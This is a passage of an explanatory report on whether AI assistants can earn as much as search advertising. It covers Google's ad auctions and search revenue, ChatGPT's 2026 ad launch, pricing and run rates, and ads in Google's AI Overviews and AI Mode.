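# Consumer AI revenue, and whether AI assistants can earn as much as search advertising

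## How search advertising makes money, and how much

An AI assistant is a consumer product that answers questions in conversation using a language model, a program that generates text. Familiar examples are ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Most of their users pay nothing. The companies that run them can make money by showing ads in or near the answers, charging a subscription for better models and higher limits, or taking a commission when a user buys something through the assistant. They can also use people's conversations to pick the ads they see on other services. Google, which runs Gemini, has also built language models into its search engine as AI Overviews (AI-written summaries above the ordinary results) and AI Mode (a conversational version of Search).

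The obvious yardstick for all of this is search advertising, meaning the ads that a search engine places beside or among its results. The search engine chooses them by the query, and advertisers usually pay by the click. People bring many of the same questions to an assistant as to a search engine, and a search engine also costs its users nothing. Google's search business brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). (Alphabet is Google's parent company.)

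### From the query to the payment

Suppose someone types "waterproof hiking boots" into Google. Shoe shops have already written their ads and told Google which searches interest them. Each has also set either a maximum price for a click or a goal, such as a target cost per sale, which Google's software uses to work out a bid for each search. When the query comes in, the software collects the ads that could match it, drops those that break the rules or fit badly, and estimates how likely this user is to click on each remaining ad. An auction among those ads then determines which of them appear, in what order and at what price. All of this happens before the page loads. An advertiser pays the price set by the auction only if the user clicks on its ad.

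The matching step used to depend mostly on keywords that the advertiser had listed, but Google has increasingly used AI models for it. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said the company had launched an improvement in how its Gemini models interpret queries almost every month for two years. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), he said more than 30% of customers' search spending went through campaign types that rely on this kind of automation.

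The following example of the auction uses invented numbers and the textbook rule. Google's live system also weighs factors such as the quality of the page an ad links to, and it only shows ads that meet minimum scores.

Each ad's score is its bid multiplied by its expected click rate. Advertiser A bids $3 a click and has an expected click rate of 10%, so its score is 0.30. Advertiser B bids $4 but has an expected click rate of 5%, so its score is 0.20. A ranks first despite its lower bid.

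A does not pay $3, however. It pays the lowest price that would still have kept it level with B:

price per click = score of the next ad ÷ own expected click rate = 0.20 ÷ 0.10 = $2.00

The same rule sets the price for B, in second place, using the score of the advertiser ranked below it. If advertiser C bids $1 and has an expected click rate of 8%, its score is 0.08. Dividing that by B's expected click rate of 5% gives the price B pays per click, 0.08 ÷ 0.05 = $1.60. The last advertiser on the page has nobody below it, so it pays a minimum that the search engine sets. Economists call this design a generalized second-price auction.

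Google doesn't rank by bid alone because it sells space on a page but gets paid only for clicks. If B were on top and paid A's bid of $3 per click, Google would earn 5% × $3 = $0.15 each time the ad appeared. With A on top, it earns 10% × $2.00 = $0.20, a third more. The rule also gives advertisers a reason to write ads that people want to click. If A's click rate doubled to 20%, its price per click would drop to $1.00. Google would still earn $0.20 per appearance, and A would get twice as many visitors for the same money.

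The other common way to price ads is by cost per thousand impressions (CPM), where the advertiser pays for the ad to appear whether or not anyone clicks. That $0.20 per appearance equals a CPM of $200, which can be used to compare search with products that sell ads by the impression.

### Four numbers that make up the revenue

One auction says little about a business that runs them all day. For the whole, there is an identity:

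revenue = queries × share of queries showing ads × clicks per such query × price per click

Suppose a search engine gets 1,000 queries and shows ads on 20% of them. If each query with ads brings 0.10 clicks on average and advertisers pay $2.00 per click, revenue is 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 × $2.00 = $40. That is 4 cents per query, the monetization rate, or 20 cents per query with ads. To increase revenue, a company has to attract more queries, show ads on more of them (part of what the trade calls ad load), get more clicks from the ads it shows, or charge more per click. Raising one of these numbers can lower another. Ads on queries where nobody wants to buy anything will mostly go unclicked, and they may annoy people into searching somewhere else.

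Alphabet reports percentage changes, but not totals, for two figures that correspond to terms in this identity. "Paid clicks" are the product of the first three terms. "Cost-per-click" (CPC) is the fourth, which Alphabet calculates by dividing its click-driven revenue by the number of paid clicks. Both figures cover "Google Search & other", a revenue line that includes ads on Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app store as well as Search. In Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it files with US regulators, paid clicks rose 6% and cost-per-click rose 7%. Together these imply growth of 13.4% (1.06 × 1.07), which matches the rise in Search & other revenue from $198.1 billion to $224.5 billion. More clicks and higher prices per click therefore contributed about equally to last year's growth.

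Growth has since come more from clicks than from prices. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from Alphabet's quarterly filing, that paid clicks rose 8% from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2026, while the price of a click rose 4%. Clicks had risen 11% over the first nine months of the year, so their growth slowed over the summer. Yet Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said that the number of queries was growing at its fastest rate in five years, as Xinhua reported. If query growth sped up while paid-click growth slowed, either a smaller share of queries showed ads than the earlier trend implied, or people clicked on the ads less. Alphabet does not publish the split between these two effects. One possible cause is AI Mode, whose use is growing faster than its earnings, according to *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*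 (Forrester, 2026).

### Why a minority of queries earns most of the money

The example uses 20% because most searches are worth nothing to an advertiser. Advertisers bid on a query like "car insurance quote" because the user is very probably about to buy something, but no one bids on searches for the capital of Mongolia or the spelling of "rhythm". The industry says a query has "commercial intent" when it suggests that the user may be about to spend money.

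The price of a click depends on the searcher's intent as well as the number of bidders. A click is worth roughly the advertiser's profit on a sale times the chance that the click leads to one. If one click in 25 brings an insurer a policy worth $500 in profit, the insurer can pay up to $20 a click before it loses money. A boot shop that makes $30 on a pair and sells to 3% of its visitors can pay no more than 90 cents.

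These differences can concentrate revenue in a small share of queries. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 queries in the earlier example show no ads. Another 150 show a mild interest in buying and bring 0.10 clicks each at $1 per click, for $15 in all. The last 50 come from people close to an expensive purchase and bring 0.10 clicks each at $5 per click, for $25. The total is still $40 and the average click still costs $2.00, but 5% of the queries earn more than 60% of the money. The real distribution is not public, but Alphabet's disclosures are consistent with this pattern. It named retail as the largest contributor to search growth at the end of 2025, and retail and finance as the drivers in early 2026. In both industries, people use search engines on the way to a purchase.

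Counts of users or queries are therefore a poor guide to revenue. Google would lose almost no ad sales if a rival took all of its spelling and trivia questions, but losing even a modest share of insurance and hotel searches would reduce its revenue noticeably. Similarly, a chatbot may handle an enormous number of conversations about homework, code and relationships that offer few opportunities to sell ads.

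Better technology can expand the range of searches that earn ad revenue. Alphabet told investors that Gemini's ability to interpret intent now lets it place ads on longer, more complicated searches that were previously hard to earn from. A query like "my feet are always wet after two hours on moorland paths" names no product, so a keyword-matching system could easily miss that the person needs boots. This is encouraging for AI assistants too, since their users tend to write long, rambling requests. But identifying what a user needs produces ad revenue only if advertisers bid to reach that user.

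### Why an ordinary search is cheap

Search ads would be much less profitable if searches cost a lot to answer. An ordinary search mostly looks things up in an index that Google built in advance by crawling the web, and Google spreads the cost of that work over every query that uses the index. It can also store and reuse the results of popular searches. One more search therefore costs very little, so Google can afford to answer the 800 unprofitable queries in the example to get the other 200.

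A language model, by contrast, produces an answer one word or part of a word at a time, and each takes a new pass of computation through the model. Inference cost is what a company spends on computing to run a trained model for its users, excluding the cost of training it. It rises with the number of users and the length of the answers, including answers to people who will never pay or click. Alphabet warned shareholders that it expects its data center costs to rise significantly because AI products take more computing power than its older ones.

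No published figure gives the cost of a single Google search, but Alphabet's accounts put an upper limit on it. In 2025 Alphabet spent $102.6 billion on "other cost of revenues", which covers the direct costs of everything it sells except payments to partners who bring in traffic or carry ads. Even if Search caused all of that spending, it would equal only 46% of Search & other revenue. The true share must be far smaller, because the total includes video licences for YouTube, the machines behind Google's cloud computing business and the phones Google makes.

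Pichai said on the earnings call for the first quarter of 2026 that the cost of core AI responses in Search had also fallen, by more than 30% since an upgrade to Gemini 3.

### The size of the benchmark

Google earned $294.7 billion from advertising in 2025. Of that, $224.5 billion came from "Search & other", $40.4 billion from YouTube ads, and $29.8 billion from ads that Google places on other companies' sites and apps (the "Google Network"). Search & other made up 56% of Alphabet's total revenue. Alphabet's annual report mentions only "trillions" of searches a year, but Google said in March 2025 that the number was more than five trillion. That puts revenue at no more than about 4.5 cents a search, and slightly less without the Gmail, Maps and Play ads that Search & other includes.

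The table shows the most recent four quarters. The second-quarter revenue comes from PPC Land, a trade news site, and the growth rate for that quarter comes from Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*.

| Quarter | Search & other revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Annualized run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $63.1 billion | 17% | $252 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $60.4 billion | 19% | $242 billion |
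| Q2 2026 | $63.3 billion | 17% | $253 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $63.35 billion | 12% | $253 billion |

The last column shows an annualized run rate, which scales the revenue of a recent short period up to twelve months, here by multiplying a quarter by four. Google's search ads have a run rate of $253 billion, while their actual revenue over the four quarters in the table was about $250 billion. For a large business that grows steadily, the two figures stay close, apart from seasonal dips like the one after Christmas.

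A fast-growing business's annual run rate is higher than its revenue over the past year. In February 2026 Pichai put Google Cloud's run rate at over $70 billion, although the division's revenue for 2025 was $58.7 billion. Both figures are correct, because a run rate projects recent revenue over a full year. The gap can be proportionally larger for a new product. A service that earns $1 million in January and adds another million every month will earn $12 million in December, which gives a run rate of $144 million, but its revenue for the year will be $78 million. A run rate based on one good month will also overstate annual revenue if the next eleven months are weaker.

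### What is left after costs

Revenue is what customers pay. Profit is what remains after costs, and it comes in several versions depending on which costs have come off.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. Of every $100 of Alphabet's 2025 revenue, about $40 went on direct costs such as partner payments, data centers and video licences, for a gross margin of 60%. About $28 more went on research, marketing and administration. The remaining $32 was operating income, an operating margin of 32%. An assistant's main direct cost is inference, so its gross margin shows whether each extra dollar of revenue exceeds the direct cost of earning it. A company with a healthy gross margin can still lose a lot of money if it spends heavily on research and training new models.

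Net income, the figure in most headlines, also includes taxes and gains or losses on investments. Lately those gains and losses have made it nearly useless for judging Google's search business. Alphabet's net income was $112.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, mostly because its stakes in other companies had gained value on paper. In the third quarter it was $26.5 billion, after an $8.7 billion loss on such stakes. Operating income barely changed, from $40.8 billion to $40.6 billion.

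Alphabet does not report Search's profit separately. The closest figure is for Google Services, the division that includes Search, YouTube, the Network, Google Play, devices and consumer subscriptions. In 2025 it earned $139.4 billion of operating income on $342.7 billion of revenue, a margin of 41%. The margin was 45.3% in the first quarter of 2026 and back to about 41% in the third, based on the $39.2 billion of operating income reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

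Search itself probably has a higher margin than the 41% for Google Services as a whole. Alphabet says that its margins on subscriptions, devices and other sales outside advertising are generally lower than those on ads, so they pull the division's average down. But Google Services does not carry the full cost of the AI it uses. Alphabet books its shared AI research, including the development of its most advanced models, outside the divisions, in an account that lost $16.8 billion in 2025. Charging all of that to Google Services would cut its margin from 41% to 36%, though this would overstate its share because the cloud business uses the models too. A company whose main product is an assistant has no such separate account for model development, so its losses are not directly comparable with Google's 41%.

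One large non-computing cost of search is traffic acquisition costs (TAC), which Google pays to others for sending it users or carrying its ads. They include payments to browser and phone makers for making Google the default search engine. TAC came to $59.9 billion in 2025, or 20.3% of advertising revenue. The rate was almost the same in the third quarter of 2026, at 20.0%, with TAC of $16.4 billion and ad revenue of $82.0 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results.

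The average combines different rates for search and other ads. Google passes most of its Network ad revenue on to the sites that carry the ads. If that means between half and all of the $29.8 billion, roughly $30 billion to $45 billion is left for the partners who direct people to Google's own services. That is between 13% and 20% of Search & other revenue.

Alphabet's profit also differs from its cash flow, because it pays for a server at once but deducts the cost from profit over several years, as depreciation. In the third quarter of 2026, its operations generated $42.3 billion in cash, and it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, mostly data centers, servers and chips for AI. Rijo calculates that this spending exceeded Google Services' operating income by about $12 billion. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from new notes and $12.4 billion from new shares that quarter. Depreciation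 on its property and equipment has already risen 49% from a year earlier, to $8.4 billion a quarter, and most of the cost of the new equipment has yet to be deducted from profit.

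## Ads in ChatGPT: how they work and what they have earned

ChatGPT ran for more than three years without ads. In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called them a "last resort", according to *ChatGPT ads are coming* by Growl, a marketing vendor. That year he also called combining advertising with AI "uniquely unsettling", according to *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

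In October 2025 Altman told an interviewer, "I actively like Instagram ads." OpenAI had hired Fidji Simo to run its applications business. Simo had spent a decade at Meta, according to the trade publication Digiday, and launched ads in the Facebook feed, according to Growl. OpenAI also needed the money. The NYU center cites internal documents projecting that the company would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026.

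On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, two days after Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). The ads began running in the United States on February 9. Anthropic, a rival, mocked the decision in Super Bowl commercials.

### Who sees the ads, and what OpenAI promises

OpenAI initially limited ads to logged-in adults on the Free plan and Go, the cheapest paid plan, according to its launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). It doesn't show ads to users who say they are under 18 or whose age its software predicts is under 18. People on the Free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages a day.

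An ad appears below ChatGPT's reply, with a "sponsored" label, the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description and an image. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (October 2026) announced a larger visual format to appear while the user waits for ChatGPT to generate an image. Tests were due to start in the US later that month.

At launch, OpenAI did not show ads in conversations about sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. The health exclusion alone limits where it can sell ads, because many people ask AI tools about health. In an OpenAI survey cited by Goldman, three in five Americans said they had recently done so.

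OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that conversations stay private from advertisers, who get only totals such as the number of views and clicks. The privacy promise does not limit OpenAI's own use of conversations. In the launch post, OpenAI said it chose ads by matching them with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past reactions to ads. Users can switch this personalization off and delete their ad data.

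A product from one partner, StackAdapt, has raised questions about the privacy promise. StackAdapt makes software for buying ads across many sites, and it lets advertisers "retarget" people who have seen a ChatGPT ad by showing them more ads on streaming television and websites. Rijo (2026), in *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display*, contrasted this with OpenAI's statement that advertisers receive only aggregate data, and noted that nobody had explained how or where viewers are matched. Advertisers can retarget people without reading their chats, but some company in the chain must be able to connect a ChatGPT ad view to a television or web browser, which it could not do with only a total number of views.

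### How ChatGPT picks an ad

A search engine has to infer what a person wants from a few words. ChatGPT usually has more information, but the useful part may be several messages back. Suppose someone asks for vegetarian recipes, mentions that eight people are coming to dinner, says they have no time to shop, and then writes "would Friday be easier?" An ad for grocery delivery would clearly fit the conversation as a whole, but nothing in the last message would match it.

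OpenAI described its ChatGPT ad system in *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, published on its *Engineering* blog on October 21, 2026. At the center of the system, a custom language model system interprets what the user wants over several turns, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). The steps below follow EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

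The software first turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It uses these to search for ads that might fit, using an index that gives up a little accuracy for speed. A language model that OpenAI has trained further for this job then interprets the chat and suggests ads. Other checks remove ads that are ineligible, irrelevant or unlikely to interest the user. They also apply the advertisers' targeting choices and OpenAI's policies, hold back campaigns that have spent their budget, and remove duplicates.

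An auction, not the language model, then decides which ad wins and what it costs. A final check can still block an ad that looks inappropriate or arrives too late to display. An ad that passes appears under the reply with a neutral introduction written by another model.

The ad system runs on separate services, models and code from those that produce ChatGPT's replies, so a failure in the ad system does not delay a reply. This separation makes it more plausible that advertisers cannot pay to influence replies, but it doesn't prove it, because outsiders can't inspect how OpenAI trains and instructs the model that writes them.

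ChatGPT's ad auction is similar to Google's. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", in which an ad's fit with the conversation counts alongside the bid. The main difference for advertisers is that they can choose keywords on Google, while on ChatGPT they can only give "context hints", which describe the conversations or topics where their product might be relevant. OpenAI does not guarantee that the ad will appear there. A boot shop, for example, cannot buy the phrase "waterproof hiking boots" and has to rely on OpenAI's models to identify people who need a pair.

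Most ChatGPT responses still contain no ads. In June 2026, the marketing vendor Evertune estimated that about 12% did (*How ChatGPT Ads Work*). OpenAI has also tested sponsored units that include several advertisers at once, with the most relevant shown first (The Keyword, *ChatGPT ads*). These let OpenAI sell more advertising without adding ad units to the conversation.

Finding enough advertisers seems to be the harder problem. To fill unused ad space in ChatGPT, OpenAI signed deals in November with Magnite and PubMatic, whose software advertisers use to buy space on many sites. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* attributes this to three people familiar with the deals. OpenAI's own system still controls which ads appear.

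### From paying for views to paying for results

At launch, advertisers could pay only by the view. The Keyword gives a default maximum bid of $60 per thousand impressions, but prices soon fell. On March 27 StackAdapt showed some buyers a presentation with prices as low as $15 per thousand, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*.

OpenAI began offering cost-per-click pricing on some ads in April. On May 5 it announced in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) that it was offering click pricing more widely, along with Ads Manager, a self-service tool that lets businesses buy ads without an agency. By the autumn OpenAI was recommending on its help page that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click.

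Prices per view and per click can be compared using the click rate. At $60 per thousand views, each view costs 6 cents. To earn as much from clicks at $3 to $5 each, OpenAI needs 1.2% to 2% of views to lead to a click. To match the $15 price, it needs only 0.3% to 0.5%. The click rates it needs are probably somewhat higher, because the $3 to $5 figures are maximum bids and the auction may charge less.

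Advertisers can now also ask OpenAI to aim for "conversions", such as purchases or sign-ups. OpenAI learns about these through code on the advertiser's website (a "pixel") or data sent by the advertiser's own systems. In the standard version, the advertiser still pays by the click, but OpenAI tries to find people who will buy after clicking. OpenAI has also introduced ads that are free unless they produce a verifiable result, EMARKETER reported in *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* (2026).

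Each of these changes moves risk from the advertiser to OpenAI. If everyone ignores an ad, the advertiser still pays when it is priced by the view, but OpenAI earns nothing for the space when it is priced by the click. If the advertiser pays only for sales, OpenAI also earns nothing when people click the ad but don't buy because the shop's website is confusing or its boots are too expensive. OpenAI seems to have needed to take on this risk to attract advertisers. By the end of August, campaigns priced by click or optimized for outcomes made up the majority, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The headline of The Information's October article, *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices*, suggests that prices also kept falling.

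### From $100 million to $3 billion

OpenAI has disclosed the size of its ad business only as annualized run rates. The earliest figure, from March, is $100 million. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) said the US pilot had already earned this amount after six weeks, while EMARKETER called it an annualized pace. EMARKETER's reading is much more plausible. Earning $100 million in six weeks would mean a run rate of about $870 million in March, and the business would then have barely grown by late August, despite opening to dozens of countries and thousands more advertisers.

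On August 31, OpenAI announced that its ads had reached a run rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. At an event in early December, Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, said the run rate had reached $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the surge around Cyber Monday, November 30 (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026).

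| Date in 2026 | Ad run rate | Advertisers | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $100 million | A small group | 1 |
| August 31 | $1 billion | About 20,000 | More than 40 |
| October 21 | – | Over 100,000 since launch | 89 |
| Before the holidays | $2 billion | – | – |
| After Cyber Monday | $3 billion | – | – |

Expansion to new countries explains part of the growth. Canada, Australia and New Zealand came first, in April, and in May OpenAI announced pilots in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Self-service buying opened across India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa at the end of August. ChatGPT ads had reached 63 countries by September 24, according to *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI added another 26 on October 21, bringing the total to 89, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.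 The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives the total as 83, which doesn't match the earlier count of 63 plus the 26 new countries.

The advertiser counts are harder to compare. According to The Information's briefing, the number rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 using the platform in October. OpenAI says that over 100,000 advertisers "have run campaigns" since the launch, which includes those that tried advertising on ChatGPT once and left. The number active in October was presumably lower.

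Even so, the typical advertiser has probably become smaller. At the August run rate, 20,000 advertisers would spend an average of about $50,000 a year each. If all 100,000 were still active when the run rate reached $2 billion, the average would be $20,000. That would fit OpenAI's statement in August that small and medium-sized businesses had become a "material share" of the business.

### Why $3 billion overstates the year

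A run rate taken just after Cyber Monday extrapolates from one of the busiest shopping weeks to the whole year. Retailers buy more ads at that time and bid against each other for the same customers, which raises prices. Most of this increase disappears in January, when Google's search revenue also dips.

The rise in the run rate from $2 billion to $3 billion also represents less money than it seems to. A $2 billion run rate is about $38 million a week, and $3 billion is about $58 million. If the surge lasted two weeks, it brought in roughly $40 million more than the earlier pace would have.

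The table below estimates ChatGPT's total ad revenue for 2026 by filling in the gaps between the announced figures. It assumes that the $100 million run rate dates from the end of March and the $2 billion one from November 20. Between those dates, the lower figures assume growth by a steady percentage, and the higher ones assume growth by a steady dollar amount. For December, the lower figure assumes an immediate return to the $2 billion pace, and the higher one assumes that the $3 billion pace lasts until New Year's Eve.

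| Period | Days | Average run rate | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 9 to March 31 | 50 | $0.05 billion | $7 million |
| March 31 to August 31 | 153 | $0.39–0.55 billion | $164–231 million |
| August 31 to November 20 | 81 | $1.44–1.50 billion | $320–333 million |
| November 20 to November 30 | 10 | $2.5 billion | $68 million |
| December | 31 | $2–3 billion | $170–255 million |
| Total | 325 | | $729–894 million |

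That gives between $0.7 billion and $0.9 billion for the year. The assumed dates have little effect on the total, which would rise by only about $30 million if the business had already reached $2 billion by the end of October and stayed there until the holidays. The estimate depends more on whether OpenAI's run rates reflected typical sales at the time. If the company had calculated them from its best days, the estimate would be too high.

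OpenAI's target for 2026 was $2.5 billion in ad revenue, and whether it will miss depends on what the target measures. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026) describes the target as $2.5 billion "by the end of the year", which could loosely mean an annualized run rate, and OpenAI's run rate passed that level on Cyber Monday. EMARKETER treats the target as revenue earned during 2026, which is the ordinary meaning of the words, and by that measure the ad business will bring in about a third of it.

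EMARKETER analyst Nate Elliott had already said in August that the goal was "all but impossible" to meet. OpenAI had earned only about $0.2 billion by the end of that month, so it would have needed an average annualized run rate of nearly $7 billion over the last four months of the year.

Either way, ads remain a small part of OpenAI's revenue. The company has projected total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, and the estimate above would be 2% to 3% of that.

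### About $3 a year per user

At the $3 billion run rate, ads bring in $3 a year for each of a billion weekly users. OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users in October, which lowers the figure to $2.50. At the pre-holiday pace, the figure is about $1.70, and estimated revenue for 2026 itself is 60 to 75 cents per user.

These averages include people who cannot see ads, such as subscribers to the more expensive plans, children, and users in countries where ads have not launched. Revenue per person who can see ads must therefore be higher. Excluding the subscribers would probably raise the average only modestly, since Free and Go users make up the vast majority of the total. Geography may matter more, because US users had ads from February, while users in the last 26 countries to get them had them for only the final ten weeks of the year.

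For comparison, Google's search business earns at most about 4.5 cents per search, so it needs at least about 55 searches to earn $2.50. It takes in $3 billion every four or five days.

### Whether the ads work for advertisers

Revenue can keep growing only if advertisers return after their first campaign, and some were unhappy in the summer of 2026. On August 12, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported that ChatGPT was placing ads in unrelated conversations. The ads brought traffic and had a reasonable click rate, but there were problems after people clicked. Later that month, several agencies complained on LinkedIn that they saw no results from ChatGPT ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

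Clicks that don't lead to sales raise a shop's advertising cost per sale. If the shop pays $4 per click and 5% of those visitors buy something, each sale costs it $80 in advertising. If the ad reaches people with only a passing interest and 1% buy, each sale costs $400. The click rate may be equally high in both cases, and OpenAI earns $4 per click until the shop stops advertising.

OpenAI has responded partly by asking for patience. Its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) for advertisers calls the service a beta and warns that delivery and spending can fluctuate while the company improves its systems. It offers no benchmarks for good performance, and explains that results depend on factors such as the ad, its relevance to the user and the page it leads to. For campaigns aimed at conversions, OpenAI says its goal is to get better results rather than to spend the whole budget.

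OpenAI also now lets some advertisers exclude their ads from conversations that contain certain phrases. Since September it has been testing "Sponsored Agents" (described in its *Reimagining advertising with AI*), which let someone who clicks an ad chat with an assistant paid for by the business. If the main weakness is what happens after the click, this is a sensible thing to test, though a sales bot could put off as many buyers as it helps.

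OpenAI has also answered the complaints with success stories. In August it cited an online shop that earned three times its ad spending in sales over 28 days, and a technology partner that found more than 80% of the traffic from ChatGPT ads came from new customers. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) summarized more success stories from October. WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each customer it gained through ChatGPT ads than its average for search ads, and 93% of the visitors the ads sent to Portland Leather, a maker of leather goods, were new.

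These results are encouraging but weaker than they look. OpenAI picked the examples, and the companies that measured the October results are its partners. A threefold return counts sales, not profit, so a shop that keeps 30 cents of each sales dollar after paying for its goods would get back 90 cents for every dollar it spent on ads. Portland Leather's figure counts visitors, who may not have bought anything. The WeightWatchers comparison is the most relevant of the four to the rivalry with search, but it relies on attribution software, which credits each new customer to an ad they encountered beforehand, even though some of them would have signed up anyway.

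The better test is to withhold the ads from some people and see how much sales differ. OpenAI is working with three measurement companies, Haus, Measured and WorkMagic, on experiments that do this by region. Suppose a company gets 1,000 orders a week in each of two similar groups of cities, and then advertises on ChatGPT in only one group. Weekly orders rise to 1,060 in the cities with ads and, perhaps because of the season, to 1,020 in those without. The ads then added about 40 orders. If they cost $4,000, each added order cost $100. Attribution software might have credited the ads with 70 orders, at $57 each, by including 30 customers who would have bought anyway.

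WorkMagic has reported one result of this general kind, a statistically significant rise in sales for Dose, a wellness brand. New customers made 67% of the added purchases. This is better evidence than the other success stories because it concerns sales that would not have happened without the ads. But it covers a single brand, and a statistically significant rise can still be too small to pay for the campaign.

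## Ads in Google's AI search, and why AI Mode earns less

In October 2026, Google told investors that AI Mode, the conversational version of Search, earns less than ordinary search results. If AI answers can earn as much, Google has the best chance of showing it, because its existing advertisers could appear in AI answers without opening a new account or learning a new system. OpenAI, by contrast, had to find advertisers for ChatGPT from scratch.

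### How an ad gets into an AI answer

An AI Overview appears on an ordinary results page, and ads can run "above, below, and within the AI response", as Schindler said on Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). The ads above and below are ordinary search ads. Google selects the ads inside an Overview using both the query and the text of the AI's answer.

Suppose someone searches for "why does my basement smell after rain". The query names no product, but the Overview may explain that damp is the likely cause and suggest a dehumidifier. Google can then show an ad for dehumidifiers next to that advice.

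Advertisers can't buy space inside AI Overviews separately. Under the rules Google set in 2025, ads there come from existing campaigns that let Google's software decide which searches to match. These include Performance Max, where the advertiser supplies a budget, a goal and some material, and Google chooses where to run the ads across Search, YouTube and its other services. Shopping campaigns, which work from a shop's product list, also qualify, as do ordinary search campaigns that use "broad match" (which matches searches related to a keyword) or AI Max (which finds searches beyond the keyword list). A business that bids only on exact phrases can still appear above or below an Overview, but not inside it.

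Google released AI Max worldwide in September 2025, and by late October hundreds of thousands of advertisers were using it. Schindler said it had "unlocked billions of net new queries" in the third quarter of 2025, meaning searches that the advertisers' campaigns had not reached before. He told an analyst later on the same call that whether people search more because of AI is a separate question.

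AI Mode gives the user a written answer instead of an ordinary results page, and the user can ask follow-up questions. Ads appear below or within the answer and come from the same kinds of campaign. AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional searches, which gives Google more text to work with, and one in five includes voice, an image or a document, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*.

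Google is also introducing "multi-turn" ads in the United States, which can appear later in an AI Mode conversation. For example, someone might ask which plants survive on a shady balcony, then how big the pots should be, and then whether anyone delivers compost. After the first question, an advertiser can only guess whether this person wants to buy anything, but by the third, a garden center has an obvious reason to bid. OpenAI takes a similar approach, choosing ChatGPT ads based on the whole conversation.

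The separate Gemini app still appears to have no ads. Google said in January that it had no current plans for them, and the ad expansion it described to investors in October covered AI Overviews and AI Mode. The app has a billion users, so Google is forgoing some revenue. But it needs the money less than OpenAI does, and it can wait to see how people react to ads in ChatGPT.

### "Approximately the same rate"

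In October 2025, JP Morgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked Schindler what had happened to clicks, prices and conversion rates in Google's AI formats. Schindler replied, "overall, we see the monetization at approximately the same rate." Investors could take comfort from that answer for much of the past year.

He was talking about AI Overviews, which he named both times he made the point on that call. All he said about AI Mode was that Google was testing ads there and that it was too early to go into details.

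A year later he did give an answer on AI Mode, telling analysts that its comparatively limited monetization had contributed to slower growth in search revenue, Abu-Fadel reports. A Chinese account of the call, 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), attributes the slowdown to exchange rates, changes in ad spending in some industries, and fast growth in AI Mode queries, which currently earn less. Google has not published the size of the gap, so press descriptions such as "well below traditional search" go beyond what it disclosed.

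The two statements are consistent because the two formats leave different amounts of room for ads. An Overview adds an answer to a results page that can still carry the usual ads, while AI Mode replaces that page. A page with an Overview could therefore earn as much as ordinary search even if nobody clicked an ad inside the Overview, as long as people kept clicking the ads around it.

The 2025 statement may also be out of date. By July 2026 Google had joined AI Overviews and AI Mode into what Pichai called "one seamless Search experience". Someone who reads an Overview can now ask a follow-up question in AI Mode. If that person would otherwise have scrolled down and clicked an ad, Google has lost a click because of the Overview, even though the page showing it had a full set of ads.

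### What slowed down in the third quarter

Google's search revenue growth slowed from 17% in the second quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third, despite the fastest growth in queries in five years. In the third quarter, paid clicks rose 8% and the price per click rose 4%, which together account for revenue growth of about 12% (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.123).

Click growth slowed during the year. Rijo reports that clicks rose 11% over the first nine months. If they rose only 8% in the last three of those months, they must have risen about 12.5% in the first six.

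| Period | Paid clicks | Price per click | Search & other revenue |
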